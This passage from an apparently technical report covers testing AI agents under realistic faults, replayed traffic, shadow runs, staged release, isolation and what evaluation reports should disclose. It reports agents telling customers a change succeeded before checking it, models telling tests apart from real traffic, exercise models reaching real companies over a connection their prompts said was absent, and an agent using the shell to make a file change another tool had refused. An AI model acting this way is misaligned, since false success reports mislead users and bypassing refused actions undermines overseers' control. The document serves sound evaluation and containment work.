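Even when the fault does occur, it can be unclear what the agent did wrong. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a flight-booking tool reported success without changing the reservation. Agents could catch this by rereading the reservation, but some did so only after telling the customer that the change was complete. Across all the benchmark's faults, agents relied on false information in 44 runs where evidence against it eventually appeared. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. The other 27 runs show that the agent didn't check in time, but not that it ignored evidence it already had.

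Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos can already test the supervisor's side by disrupting Pods, networks, storage and clocks in Kubernetes. According to *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), people have historically used such tools separately from agent evaluations. Running an agent benchmark while these tools cause disruptions would be a sensible next step. A false clock can shorten an idle test, but it only affects timers on the test machine. An outside provider's cache and login tokens still expire on the provider's clock.

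### Replayed traffic, shadow runs, staged release and soak tests

Evaluations built from production traffic use real work that people gave to a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

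Simulating traffic makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated traffic and 5.4% of real traffic as an evaluation, but it recognised traditional benchmarks almost every time.

To test coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions and had another model simulate the tools, because rerunning old commands on live systems could be dangerous. When that model had access to the original repository and recorded tool replies, the simulated sessions became almost indistinguishable from real ones. But a simulated tool doesn't run out of memory or leave an orphan process. The method also regenerates only one response at a time, so it can't show what happens after a restart or a week of compaction.

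In a shadow run, the new agent receives live work alongside the existing system, but nothing it does takes effect. The agent can run this way under the real supervisor for weeks. Because its actions are blocked, however, it may try to open a ticket, fail to find it, and try again. A stand-in ticket system that records the agent's changes avoids this, although it may not enforce the same permissions as the real one.

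Staged release gives the agent real permissions for a small share of the work, then gradually more. It can expose all four conditions, but only if they occur at each stage. Datadog's rollout, for example, was careful but never included the restart that mattered. A team can fix this by scheduling a restart, a credential expiry and an idle period before each expansion.

A soak test runs the agent for a long time under realistic load. It helps find faults that build up, such as growing memory use, a full disk or lost instructions. A constant load can hide faults that involve idle time, so the schedule needs quiet nights as well as busy days.

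This is how the methods compare:

| Method | Conditions it covers | Conditions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, and Li | Environment: faulty, late or lost replies | Permission, lifecycle, persistence |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Environment and permission | Lifecycle, persistence |
| Xu | Lifecycle, saved records, invalid authorisation | Most of the environment |
| Mastouri and colleagues | Lifecycle and persistence | Permission, memory limits |
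| Replayed production traffic | Part of the environment: realistic histories and tool replies | Permission, lifecycle, persistence |
| Shadow run | Environment, lifecycle, persistence | Permission to make real changes |
| Staged release | All four, if they occur during the stage | Rare events that nobody triggers |
| Soak test | Environment and persistence, plus lifecycle with planned restarts | Permission, if it uses a test account |

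### Cost and reproducibility

Few teams can run 3,000 hours of tests for every release. Killing the agent ten times at each of the five points takes about eight hours with ten-minute tasks. Ten clean results at a point are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% there, so this shorter test would catch common faults and miss rare ones. That may be enough for an agent that writes reports someone can regenerate. An agent that makes payments needs more repetitions, or a payment service that rejects duplicates whatever the agent does.

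Realistic tests are also hard to repeat exactly, because the model and the surrounding services keep changing. Xu recorded the model's responses once and reused them in every trial. This requires few model calls and isolates faults in the harness, but it can't show how a model would react to an unexpected error. Mastouri and colleagues used a live model with its version fixed and its temperature set to zero. A tester can use both methods, reproducing a harness fault with recorded responses and then repeating the task with the live model to see how often it copes with the fault.

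### Privacy and the risk of real harm

Production data makes a test more realistic but exposes other people's messages. OpenAI removed identifying information and used conversations only from ChatGPT users who allowed their data to improve its models. When WildChat, a public collection of conversations, was used instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so outsiders can get useful but less accurate estimates. For an email agent, an invented inbox with the same number and lengths of messages as a real one would test compaction without using anyone's private mail. A shadow run, however, needs live data, so its logs should have the same access and deletion rules as production.

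More realistic tests can do more damage. Chaos tests often run on live production services. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that new ones replace them. A replacement server can handle web requests, but it can't reverse a payment that an agent has sent twice. Tests that kill agents should therefore start on copies of production services.

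Isolation must hold whatever the agent tries or believes. In the 2026 cybersecurity exercises, models reached real companies through a connection that, according to their prompts, didn't exist. Network rules outside the container should therefore block everything except the model provider and the test services. The harness's permission settings aren't enough, because Li and colleagues found that an agent could still use the shell to make a file change that another tool had refused.

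Test credentials should belong to a separate cloud account, so that even the broadest one can't reach production data or backups. Outgoing email should go to a server that delivers nothing. The test also needs a spending limit and a way to shut down the agent from another machine.

Before the first run, a simple script running under the agent's account should try to reach an outside website, the production database and the backups. The test begins only if every attempt fails. During the run, an alarm on outgoing traffic provides a second check that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

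These restrictions remove some real conditions, such as the production ticket system's rate limits. The first stage of a release can expose the agent to those conditions while its permissions are limited, for example to opening tickets in one project.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

A success rate is hard to interpret without the conditions behind it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) sets a good example for two of them. Its appendix gives the full headless commands for both agents, the 1,800-second time limit, the permission settings, and the environment variables that the researchers set or removed. Jarmak's list adds retry rules, timeouts, resource limits and the exact kill points. Together with the faults described above, this suggests the following minimum:

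| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Environment | Versions of the model, harness and tools; variables; network access; memory, processor and time limits |
| Permission | The account, the approval mode, what each credential could reach, and whether any expired |
| Lifecycle | Which supervisor started the agent, with what settings, and the number and timing of stops, kills, restarts and updates |
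| Persistence | The longest session and idle period, the number of compactions, and which storage survived a replacement |
| People | Every answer, correction or restart that a person supplied |
| Results | Planned, completed and excluded runs; how often each fault actually occurred; how the tester checked the outcome |

A report with no failures should also include the upper limit on the failure rate. For the notes agent, it might read: "Kubernetes started every run with 4 GB of memory. The testers killed ten runs at each of five points and found no duplicate tickets, so the rate of duplicates at each point could still be as high as 26%. The longest session lasted nine hours and compacted twice. No credential expired." Someone planning to run the agent for a month could see that longer sessions and expired logins still need testing.
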